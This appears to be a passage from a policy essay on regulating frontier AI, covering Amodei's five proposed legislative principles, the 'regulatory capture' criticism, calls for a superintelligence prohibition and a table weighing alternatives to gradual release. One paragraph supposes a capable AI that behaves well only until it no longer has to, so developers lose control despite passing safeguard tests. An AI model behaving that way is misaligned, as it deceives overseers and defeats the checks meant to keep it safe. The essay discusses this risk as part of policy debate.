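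Amodei wants a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for American legislation:

- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin to use it internally.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- A waiting period would act as a speed limit on AI that improves AI.
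- The government would have ways to pace the frontier as a whole, including the power to block risky training.

This covers much of what OpenAI's proposal leaves out. It includes evaluators, a government that can refuse approval, and at least one specific number. It also applies to models inside the companies before any release. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry. But the essay is an early outline. Congress would have to decide how much stronger a model must be before the waiting period applies, and that decision could matter more than whether the wait is 60 or 90 days.

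Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also admits to a tension in the company's strategy, because it can influence competitors most when it leads the race, but leading makes everyone go faster.

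### Too self-serving or too weak

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when companies shape the rules of their industry for their own benefit. A rule that costs $30 million a year to follow would take 0.06% of the income of a company that earns $50 billion a year, and 30% of the income of one that earns $100 million. The large company might welcome such a rule if it kept the small one out of the market.

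The worry is reasonable, and a waiting period that applied to everyone would also tend to keep the leading company ahead. But Amodei is asking for the government to have the power to stop his own company's training, and companies that want protection from competitors don't usually ask for that. Anthropic also delayed its next model before any law required it to. Congress could address part of the objection by applying the rules only to the most powerful models and writing the thresholds itself. Sacks's objection applies at least as well to the administration's own arrangement, in which companies negotiate with officials under rules that the public can't read.

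In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also distrusts Amodei, but for nearly the opposite reason. Responding to the first essay in the series, from September, he agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, and he thinks regulation can change a technology's direction. He objected to letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. He thinks the way to prevent self-interested rules is to have someone else make them. The November essay partly addresses his objection by proposing legislation, though Anthropic still wrote the first draft.

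Others think the developers' limits are too weak. Downes calls OpenAI's principles "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". A limit that moves whenever developers feel more confident may never stop anything. People who want a halt have a deeper objection, which is that a developer could demonstrate its safeguards honestly, pass the threshold and still lose control. This could happen if a capable system behaves well only until it no longer has to, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Waiting would then be enough only if researchers used the time to solve a problem that they don't yet know how to solve.

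The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a stricter rule, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient, but the proposal doesn't say to whom. Under the prohibition, the developer would have to convince scientists and the public. Altman and Brockman write that society should decide how far AI may surpass people, but they don't propose a way for it to do so.

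Supporters of a halt can point out that governments have already restricted biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human embryos. Opponents answer that fewer powerful companies opposed those bans, and that a country that stops alone may let another take the lead. Even a mild slowdown lacks political support in Washington. Trump agreed in September to share information on AI dangers with China, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot" (Condon). If the lead is that large, the country could slow down a little without losing it.

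### What each alternative keeps

Altman argued that gradual release lets developers learn from use, gives society time to adjust, and spreads the benefits widely. Restricted access, delay and shared limits each give up some of these advantages.

| Alternative | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Building in private | Learning from the developer's own tests | Learning from outside users, early warning for society, and access until the end |
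| Restricted access | Learning from real use, and wide access to most abilities | Equal access to the strongest abilities |
| Government access before release | Public release, usually within weeks | Some speed, and public scrutiny if the tests stay secret |
| A pause or waiting period | Existing products and the people who use them | Earlier benefits from the next model, and some of the developer's lead |
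| Shared limits | Progress in steps, with time to learn before each one | The freedom to keep building, and perhaps superintelligence itself |

Pauses and shared limits can also slow AI's overall progress, which gradual release can't. In the earlier example, society can absorb only 6 of AI's 12 units of progress a year. Smaller steps left the yearly shortfall at 6 units, but slowing AI to 9 units a year would halve it to 3. One company that pauses alone achieves much less, because its competitors keep making progress.
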